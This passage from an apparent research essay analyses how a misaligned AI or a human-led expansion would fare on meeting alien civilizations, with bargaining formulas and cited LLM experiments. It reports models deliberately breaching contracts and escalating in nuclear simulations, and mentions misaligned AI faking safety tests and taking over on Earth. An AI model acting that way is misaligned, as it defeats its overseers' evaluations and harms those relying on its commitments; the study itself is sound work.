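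We have not yet observed any expanding civilizations whose strength we could measure. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes that such civilizations are quiet. If so, surveys for waste heat can't show how strong they are or how much they differ in strength, though the grabby model can still limit estimates of how densely they are spread through space.

Engineering could provide evidence sooner. A working self-replicating factory would give a first measurement of how fast industry can double from a small start. Progress towards known physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, would help show whether technological maturity is realistic. If many fields approached such limits and then stalled, even with AIs doing the research, the two sides would seem more likely to be equally strong when they met. If new physics kept moving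 the limits, a head start of hundreds of millions of years would be much more dangerous to the side that started later.

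## How much the other civilization keeps under each outcome

A harsh treaty can take most of a civilization's galaxies and leave its goals alone, while subversion by message can do the reverse. To compare such outcomes, take value kept to mean what the civilization achieves by its own standards, as a fraction of what it would have achieved had it met nobody. A rough formula is

$$\text{value kept} = s(1-w) + e$$

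Here s is the fraction the civilization holds of the resources it would have held alone, and w is the fraction of those holdings it spends on arms or loses in war. The gain or loss from what the neighbour does with everything else is e. A civilization that meets nobody has s = 1 and w = e = 0, so it keeps 1. If it would have armed itself even without a neighbour, w counts only the extra.

The value the other civilization keeps must be measured by the standards it held before contact. Otherwise, a paperclip maximizer could raise that measure by rewriting the civilization to want paperclips.

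The table applies the formula to two civilizations whose homes are 3 billion light-years apart and whose frontiers move at half the speed of light. The shares for the two fixed borders come from Olson's geometry. The other numbers are guesses that only illustrate how the formula works.

| Outcome | s | w | e | Value kept | Term that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed border, equal starts | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | s |
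| Fixed border, late start | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | s |
| Armed border, equal starts | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.57 | s |
| Negotiated division | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.67 | s |
| Long war | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | s overall, w for the war itself |
| Absorption with a reserved territory | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | s |
| Absorption with no reserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s |
| Merger of compatible goals | 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 | e |

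If the border holds, most of what the other civilization loses is territory the AI reached first. If both started expanding at the same time, the civilization would have to devote 59 per cent of its resources to arms to lose as much that way as it loses in territory.

The civilization keeps slightly more under a negotiated division because trade brings in a little more than inspections use up. This assumes the deal leaves the border where it was. If the neighbour could win a war and demanded 45 per cent of the civilization's territory in exchange for peace, s would fall to 0.35, the same as for a late start.

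The civilization keeps 0.38 less after the long war than it would with an undefended border. Of that, 0.13 is territory the neighbour captured and 0.25 is destruction and military spending. The reserve in the next row is 3 per cent of the original territory, as in the earlier example of surrender to a much stronger side.

Only the merger lets a civilization do better than it would have done alone. The two territories together are 1.26 times as large as what either side could have filled alone, and the table assumes that the successor serves each side's goal 90 per cent as well as if it had no other goal. That assumption could hold if one side wanted proofs and the other wanted paperclips, but two AIs that needed the same energy would each get only about 0.63 of what they would have had alone, the same as if they had divided the territory with a border.

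### When there are many neighbours

A crowded universe would leave each civilization much less than the table suggests. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) simulates civilizations that appear at random, expand at 80 per cent of the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first. At Finnveden's median estimate of how common they are, an expansion from Earth arrives first in 0.5 per cent of the space it could reach. Averaging over his full range of estimates, which includes much emptier universes, raises this to about 5 per cent. Another civilization that started at about the same time should expect a similar share, so its s would be nearer 0.05 than 0.63.

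These averages rely on the same weighting as the self-indication assumption, so anyone who rejects it should expect a larger share.

Earth's share varies widely between two possible universes in Cook's Center on Long-Term Risk report. One produces about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe. An expansion from Earth gets 0.1 per cent of the volume that light could still reach, or about 0.2 per cent of what it could have filled alone at its speed. The other universe produces about 150 expanding civilizations, and Earth's gets 49 per cent of what it could have filled alone. In the crowded universe, 62 per cent of civilizations are larger than Earth's, so its neighbours would typically do a little better than Earth. They would typically do worse in the emptier one, where about 80 per cent are smaller.

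In a crowded universe, however, no single neighbour causes most of the loss. Finnveden estimates that if nobody expanded from Earth, other civilizations would eventually take 64 per cent of the space that Earth would have settled first, and the rest would stay empty. Under different assumptions, his estimate ranges from roughly 50 to 80 per cent. All of Earth's neighbours together would therefore lose only about 3 per cent of the space Earth can reach. Earth would also add little to their need for weapons, since only about 1.7 per cent of that space would go from one claimant to more than one.

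In *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Maxime Riché prefers an estimate of 84 per cent to Finnveden's 64 per cent. The higher figure comes from measuring areas on Cook's graphs, so it depends on Cook's assumptions. Riché's speculative allowance for stars that would burn out before anyone else arrived lowers it to about 79 per cent.

Riché shows that such a figure depends on decision theory. The estimates of 64 and 84 per cent are both averages over possible universes that give more weight to universes with more exact copies of humanity, so neither measures how full the universe is. This weighting makes sense for someone who thinks that in choosing for themselves they also choose for all their copies. Someone who counts only the direct effects of their own choice should use a much lower figure, at most 50 per cent on Cook's numbers and 1 per cent on Finnveden's.

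### If a small territory is nearly enough

The formula treats value as proportional to resources, so half the galaxies are worth half as much. That is right for a paperclip maximizer but badly wrong for an AI that wants to keep one vault safe. Such an AI loses almost nothing by giving up distant galaxies, as long as the vault survives.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, examines this question for human ethics. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a low enough upper limit, a good society confined to the solar system might achieve most of the possible value. In an illustrative comparison, Forethought gives such a society 0.8 on a bounded view and a token 0.0001 on an unbounded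 one.

The next table applies three possible rules to a civilization that could have filled 5 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. Under the middle rule, each doubling of territory, starting from one star, adds the same amount of value. The bounded rule uses Forethought's figure of 0.8 for a single solar system.

| Territory kept | Value proportional to resources | Equal gain from each doubling | Low upper limit |
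|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.63 | 0.99 | Nearly 1 |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.98 | Nearly 1 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.92 | Nearly 1 |
| One galaxy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.53 | Nearly 1 |
| One solar system | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 | 0.8 |

The rule for valuing resources can decide whether a civilization should fight. Suppose it can surrender and keep a 2 per cent reserve, or fight with a 40 per cent chance of holding its original 63 per cent. Fighting uses up 30 per cent of what it holds, and losing leaves it with nothing. If value is proportional to resources, fighting is worth about 0.18 and surrender 0.02, so it should fight. If each doubling of resources counts equally, fighting is worth about 0.39 and surrender 0.92, so it should surrender.

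A civilization that is content with few resources may get a small share, because Nash's bargaining rule gives less to a side whose benefit from extra resources levels off. The small share would hardly matter to that civilization, provided the other side kept to the deal.

Forethought argues that an upper limit on value makes losing territory less serious only if the limit applies to what one civilization adds. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, any one civilization adds only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, the value it adds is almost proportional to its territory, so a civilization that lost half its territory would again lose about half of what it could have added.

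This is an argument about which human moral views are plausible, and it doesn't show what an alien or an AI would want. Many goals for an AI would have a low limit because they concern one object or one place. But an AI with such a goal has less reason to expand, so the civilizations that hold the most territory are probably the ones that care most about losing it.

### If the neighbour's territory matters too

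A civilization may care what happens in galaxies it doesn't own. Let x be how good the neighbour's use of a galaxy is by the civilization's standards, with its own use counting as 1. With equal starts and no arms, each side holds 0.63, so value kept is

$$0.63 + 0.63x$$

The civilization does better than it would have done alone if x is above about 0.59, and if x is −1 it keeps nothing.

A late start makes x matter more. The earlier side ends up with about 1.37 times as much territory as the later side could have filled alone, partly because it reaches places the later side never could. The value the later side keeps is then 0.35 + 1.37x, which is above 1 if x is 0.5 and below zero if x is less than about −0.26. An AI that wanted no staples anywhere could therefore keep a third of its possible territory and still regard the outcome as worse than never having existed.

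Upper limits on value can make the neighbour's conduct matter even more. Forethought considers views on which good and bad things are added up separately and each total has a limit. If one solar system of good things gives a civilization a value of 0.8, one solar system of equally bad things subtracts 0.8. A neighbour with 10²² stars that used just one of them for something terrible would reduce the value the civilization keeps from nearly 1 to about 0.2. A civilization with these values would have little reason to fight over territory and a strong reason to interfere in its neighbour's affairs.

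The civilization might instead be able to trade for a change in its neighbour's behaviour. In an example from Finnveden, a neighbour experiments on minds without regard for their suffering, and the civilization offers it territory in return for using the future equivalent of anaesthetic. If the suffering makes e −0.2 and the neighbour would end it for territory worth 0.01, the civilization gains 0.19 from the deal.

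The danger is that the neighbour could start doing terrible things to extract concessions for stopping. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, discuss this problem in deals between groups of humans. They think partial moral agreement combined with trade is a more plausible route to a very good future than full agreement, but warn that threats to destroy value could cancel or reverse the gains. A civilization that cares about the whole universe gives its neighbours more to threaten, so the concern that makes e positive when the neighbour is kind can make it very negative if the neighbour is ruthless.

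### Whose standards to use

All the figures so far measure how well the other civilization does by its own standards. By this measure, a paperclip maximizer that keeps 63 per cent of its galaxies does as well as a society of happy people that keeps the same share, though most humans would not consider these outcomes equally good.

Soares has ranked how good a region of space would be under different controllers, judged by the values humans would hold after much more thought. He puts humans with an aligned superintelligence first, then humans who never build one, then a randomly chosen evolved alien species, and misaligned AI last. He has a "vague intuition" that value drops by a large factor at each step, and all his figures are guesses.

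He ranks aliens above misaligned AI mainly because evolution shaped both humans and aliens, which makes their values more likely to overlap. He also doubts that most AIs would be conscious. He is about 90 per cent confident that if humans produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1 per cent would have experiences. He is much less sure about aliens, and thinks it two or three times as likely that few advanced species are conscious as that many are. He acknowledges that overlap could also make aliens worse than AI, because a species that understands suffering might want to cause it, but he guesses that such species are rare.

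Suppose each step down the ranking divides a galaxy's value by ten. By human values, a galaxy is then worth 1 under humans with aligned superintelligence, 0.01 under evolved aliens and 0.001 under a misaligned AI. The AI reduces a galaxy's value by 0.009 if it takes it from the aliens, but by 0.999, about 111 times as much, if humans with aligned superintelligence would otherwise have settled it. By this measure, most of the damage happens when the AI takes over on Earth, long before it meets another civilization.

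Soares also suspects that humans would be better off meeting aliens than being alone, even though they would hold less space. In the formula, this means e is greater than 1 − s. With equal starts at half the speed of light, e would have to exceed 0.37. That is hard to reconcile with his view that a galaxy held by aliens is worth orders of magnitude less than one held by humans, unless most of the gain comes from the contact itself or a small human territory is nearly enough. He does expect much of the value to come from the two civilizations' interaction and from the fairness of each having its share, but he doesn't say how much, which makes his view harder to judge.

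An impartial observer would give no extra weight to anyone for being human. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, a forum essay, argues that people who extend moral concern to cows and shrimp can't easily exclude advanced aliens without "planetism". It grants that humans might produce more moral value per unit of energy than other species, but says there is no evidence that they would be far from average. Riché similarly assumes that humanity is probably typical, and so suggests that spacefaring civilizations may be about equally good.

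Soares would reply that every standard comes from somewhere, and that concern for strange minds is itself a human value. He doesn't think this means humans should be indifferent to who runs a galaxy. The disagreement is partly about facts, since someone who wants flourishing everywhere still needs to know how much of it aliens would produce.

Finnveden provides a way to see how much this matters. Let h be the value of a galaxy in human hands, a its value in alien hands, and q the chance that aliens would have settled it otherwise. Each galaxy that a human-led expansion settles then adds, on average,

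$$h - qa$$

With q at 0.64, this is 0.36h if aliens are as good as humans, 0.68h if they are half as good, and almost h if Soares is right. If aliens do as much harm as humans do good, it rises to 1.64h, because settling a galaxy also keeps aliens out of it.

The impartial standard also changes which losses from a war count. In the long war in the first table, the other civilization lost 0.13 in captured territory and 0.25 in destruction and arms. If both sides use galaxies equally well, an impartial observer counts only the 0.25 and whatever the neighbour wasted. The captured territory is also a loss if the neighbour turns it into paperclips that nobody enjoys.

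## Whether it matters if the expansion is led by AI or by humans

If humans with aligned AI led the expansion from Earth, an encounter would follow the same physics, with the same speed limit on probes and the same difficulty in hitting a neighbour's moving habitats. The humans would also have AI to design their machines and negotiate for them, so a misaligned AI would have no obvious advantage in engineering or bargaining. The two could still differ in how soon they set out, how united they are, what they want and whether they care about the neighbour. Most of this rests on argument, though experiments on language models provide a little evidence about crises and bargaining.

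### Speed and delay

Humans might spend a long time debating whether to settle other galaxies, while an AI could launch as soon as it had the means. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that a century either way looks negligible on an astronomical timescale, and Olson's formulas support this. Suppose the two civilizations' homes are 3 billion light-years apart and their frontiers move at 0.9 of light speed. If the neighbour starts today and the humans start a million years later, the humans lose about 0.04 per cent of the territory they would have held with an equal start. With a delay of 100 million years, they lose about 4 per cent. With a delay of a century, they lose one part in 23 million, which is still some 700 galaxies at the density Hanson and colleagues use.

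Humans lose much more by delaying if the neighbour started long ago. Even if they launch on first seeing its expansion, they keep only about 6 per cent of what they could have filled alone, and they would lose nearly a third of that by waiting another 100 million years. After about 340 million years, the neighbour's frontier would reach their home.

A lasting difference in speed matters more than any time humans are likely to lose to debate. If both civilizations started at the same time and the human frontier moved 1 per cent slower than its neighbour's, humans would lose about 6 per cent of their territory, as much as if they had started 140 million years late. If it moved 10 per cent slower, they would lose about half. Humans might be slower because they carried living passengers or took more care at each stop, but they could avoid most of the slowdown by sending machines ahead and letting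 people follow.

The neighbouring civilization has less at stake than the humans do. If the humans start 100 million years late or travel 1 per cent slower, the neighbour gains only about 3 per cent more territory, because some of the space the humans lose is distant and goes unsettled. Unless humans were much slower than an AI, the neighbour would have little territorial reason to care which of them it met.

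### Readiness to fight

A misaligned AI that wanted only resources would not consider pride or public opinion when deciding whether to attack. It would also be patient, but patience can lead to war. In Fearon's model, a very patient side goes to war over almost any sudden and lasting loss of strength, whereas a human government that cared mainly about the next few centuries might accept the same loss.

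Wiblin makes an exception to his peaceful forecast for attackers with ideological motives, and humans have more such motives than a paperclip maximizer does. Humans might go to war over how a neighbour treated the minds in its territory, which the AI wouldn't care about. Soares expects humans to protect such victims through trade, but he also imagines them finding a region overrun by something that looks vaguely alive but clearly isn't conscious. They might keep some of it in museums and carry out a "cleanup operation" on the rest. A machine civilization that failed the humans' test for consciousness might be safer next to an AI that didn't care whether it was conscious than next to humans, if the AI couldn't profit from attacking.

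A war is more likely to start somewhere along the border if the expansion is led by many human factions than if it is led by a single AI. If a thousand independent human groups along the border each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent. A single AI with the same chance would probably never attack, but if it did, it could attack along the whole border. If that counts as a thousand local attacks, the expected number of attacks is the same in both cases. A neighbour that could survive many small wars but not one large one should therefore prefer the factions.

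Language models escalate readily in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcements matched the actions about 70 per cent of the time. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, even when it was losing.

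Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of its games with one. Its typical peak of escalation also rose, from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Two civilizations expanding through space would face a deadline too. However, Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

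*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected a much larger set of answers, about 380,000, by giving eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying the details, and asking every question five times. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. The five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

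Given that inconsistency, copies of one of these models on different stretches of border would not have treated a neighbour alike if they couldn't consult each other. This is true at least at the setting used, which deliberately lets answers vary. A mature AI could presumably remove the randomness or give every copy the same sequence of random numbers.

Neither experiment shows that AI is more warlike than people, since neither had human players. Payne cites earlier work in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But models learn strategy largely from human writing, and in these tests they were acting out human roles. Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. A misaligned AI pursuing its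 own goals would not be acting out a human role, so such figures are very weak evidence of how it would treat a neighbour.

### Making and keeping agreements

A single AI could accept a treaty on behalf of all its copies, if they still shared its goals. A human-led expansion might need the consent of many groups, any of which could later break the treaty. Humans who kept control of their AI could also change their minds, so a neighbour might trust their commitments less. If Dai is right about AIs that accept human control, the neighbour might be unable to merge with such an AI at all.

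Humans who cared about their neighbour might keep a treaty even after they could profit from breaking it, which a paperclip maximizer would not do. But the neighbour would have trouble checking their goodwill from millions of light-years away, so it would probably demand the same inspections that it would demand of an AI, even though it might be safer with the humans.

Both kinds of expansion would negotiate through AI, so experiments on AI negotiators are relevant to both. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models. The buyer had private information about demand for a product and had to agree with the seller on a quantity and a payment. The models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. The delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains,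 under the experiment's assumptions about the value lost by waiting. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group almost never did.

There might not be time for three rounds at a border, since the fastest frontiers in the earlier example had time for only one message before contact.

The level of patience in each model's instructions affected the division of the gains most, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu could explain. A human society could therefore tell its AI to bargain more patiently than its people felt. In the experiment, though, each model was given the other's stated patience and had no reason to question it. A real neighbouring civilization might suspect that the humans would overrule their negotiator if talks went on too long.

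Knowing what the other side wants may help less than one would expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that models worked out their partner's preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better terms as a result. Opening offers largely determined the outcome.

The models were worse at keeping agreements than at reaching them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models that played customers often broke contracts with suppliers who were honouring them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, and breaches remained common even when the contracts were easy to fulfil. The models also retaliated against cheats in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games.

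*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) likewise found that recent models consistently cheat in one-off social dilemmas, where each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. Contracts that tied payments to outcomes and mediators that could decide for the players did the most to restore cooperation. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. Two isolated civilizations would keep the same partner, but they would have no mediator.

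These results fit Soares's picture of trading partners who behave only because a treaty backed by force makes them. They don't show that humans would be more reliable, because the experiments tested models against other models and programs. The models also don't resemble an AI that has had millions of years to study bargaining and could lose its whole territory by bargaining badly.

### Concern for the neighbour

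Soares predicts that humans would be kind to aliens, based on how people's concern for others has widened over recorded history. He expects humans to stay kind even if the aliens never return the kindness, but not to give away stars for the sake of equality.

Human kindness would matter most to a weak neighbour. If the two sides are equally strong, the difficulty of attacking protects the other civilization whether AI or humans lead Earth's side. If Earth's side could easily win, a paperclip maximizer would leave its neighbour little or nothing, while kind humans might let it keep everything it had settled. In the illustrative figures, the value kept is 0.02 or less with the maximizer and about 0.63 with kind humans.

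The human record is less reassuring than the trend Soares describes. People have repeatedly conquered weaker societies, and they still keep vast numbers of animals in factory farms although they know how the animals live. A few thousand years of history is also a short record from which to forecast hundreds of millions of years. A human-led expansion could be directed by tyrants with cruel values, and Wiblin says that whether humans would be better than some other species that might settle the galaxy depends partly on avoiding such tyranny.

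Soares thinks humans care about strangers because of accidents in their evolution, not because such concern comes automatically with intelligence. People's success depended on more than their close family, they weren't clever enough to calculate the payoff of every favour, and natural selection had too little time to narrow their sympathies. He guesses that many alien species would be grudging trading partners who would kill humans if they could, and that a smaller number would be friendly. An AI's history would be different again, so it would have even less reason to share this concern unless its training happened to instil some.

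The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs could be good successors to humanity. He doesn't assume that whatever they chose to do would be worthwhile, because he finds it as realistic to compare AIs with corporations as with children. Still, in 2018 he guessed that an unaligned AI's own achievements might recover about 25 per cent of the value that humanity would lose by failing at alignment, though he said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. The 25 per cent guess is far more hopeful than Soares's ranking, which puts misaligned AI last by a wide margin.

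In Christiano's thought experiment, humans simulate the evolution of life on a planet until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own. They predict what that civilization would do if building its own AI carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If it would rather hand its world to strangers who had passed the same test, the humans hand their world to it. If every civilization did this, the cooperative ones would in effect swap worlds, and the others would be left facing the risk from their own AI. The test would select the civilizations that received worlds for dealing fairly with strangers, which is what a neighbouring civilization would want, even though nobody had designed them to share human values.

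Christiano calls the scheme implausible and hopelessly impractical. In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that predicting an alien society's choices could be about as hard as aligning an AI, and Christiano noted that the simulated people might realize they were in a simulation and perform for their observers. At most, the example suggests that a decent unaligned AI is possible, not how often ordinary training would produce one. Christiano still strongly prefers aligned AI because it leaves humans free to decide later.

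*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a forum post responding to Christiano, suggests that people rate unaligned AI so low mainly because they picture a paperclip maximizer. The evidence is a Twitter poll, but the warning against relying on that picture is fair. Paperclip maximizers are popular examples because their choices are easy to work out, but that doesn't make them likely. An AI trained on human writing might end up with a distorted version of human concern instead of none. Distorted concern could be worse for a neighbouring civilization than indifference if it led the AI to interfere.

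Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose experiences matter morally and an AI that wants good things to happen. An AI of the first kind could live a rich and happy life and still treat neighbouring civilizations terribly.

### What each could offer in trade

A paperclip maximizer would trade only for what helped it make or protect paperclips. Humans would want many more things, including other civilizations' art and history, their company, and better treatment for the minds in those civilizations' territory. A neighbouring civilization could supply some of these using almost none of its resources.

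Humans might also settle for less territory to avoid a war. Bostrom points out that people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, while an AI that valued each galaxy equally would be indifferent. In the earlier dispute over a region worth 100, side B would accept no less than 25. If B were human, already held another 100 securely, and valued each doubling of its total equally, it would accept about 16. The range of possible deals would grow from 30 units to 39, making agreement easier, but the neighbour may take most of the difference.

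The AI might be a better partner than humans for sharing galaxies, because a human-led expansion full of digital minds could compete with its neighbour for the same energy. The neighbour might still accept a worse deal from humans to keep the AI's machines out of its galaxies.

### Making a misaligned AI a better neighbour

The comparison so far treats a misaligned AI's character as given. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Finnveden asks whether humans could influence it even if they failed to align the AI. He lists several traits that would make such an AI better for others to deal with, aliens included:

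- It has no spite, meaning that it doesn't value frustrating what others want.
- It gains less from each extra unit of resources as it acquires more.
- It follows a decision theory that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose, which could give it a reason to cooperate with them.
- Its values are "porous", which presumably means open to influence from the values of others.

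Finnveden thinks this might work because such traits are much simpler than human values. Some kinds of training might often produce a trait like lack of spite, whereas only a highly targeted search would produce something as complex as human values. He suggests studying how models' personalities depend on their training data, for example by comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also play cooperative games. Purely competitive training seems more likely to produce spite. He would also like experiments that give current models surrogate goals and test whether the models try to preserve those goals when they design their successors.

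As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that tested best. Finnveden thinks this has a large chance of failing, partly because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake the results. Extra training might also fix only behaviour that people can test, and they can't test how an AI would act when it meets another civilization.

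The traits would also have to last through the hundreds of millions of years before contact, when an AI might redesign itself many times. Lacking spite and gaining less from extra resources both weaken its bargaining position, so it would have a motive to change both traits. Finnveden's proposals seem to take little effort compared with the possible benefit, but no experiment has yet shown that such a trait would survive even one redesign by a capable AI.

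### Which of them a neighbour would prefer

Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-scale civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks that if the host has norms, humans have moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them, and insisting on human values at any cost would be arrogant.

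He believes in a host partly because the universe may be infinite, which would make powerful civilizations almost certain to exist somewhere. That gives no reason to expect one within reach, or to think such civilizations have agreed on anything. But part of his argument applies even if there is only one neighbour. He suggests that an AI's cooperativeness plausibly matters more to others than its goals do. They could find a cooperative AI a valuable trading partner even if it was not fully aligned with them, but might prefer that a quarrelsome one had never existed. By that standard, a neighbour could do worse with a proud and divided humanity than with a misaligned AI that reliably kept its bargains.

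Bostrom also thinks others' preference depends on what kinds of AI failed alignment produces. If it produces AIs with various competing, resource-hungry goals, others would probably prefer that humans succeeded. If it nearly always produces the same goal, a neighbour that was itself a misaligned AI might hope humans failed. Two AIs that both wanted paperclips to exist, no matter who made them, would have nothing to fight over, and each would value the other's territory as much as its own. If both started at the same time and expanded at half the speed of light, each would achieve 1.26 times what it could have achieved alone.

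A shared goal keeps two AIs from competing only if the goal doesn't refer to the AI that has it. Two AIs that each cared only about their own internal counter would still compete for every galaxy.
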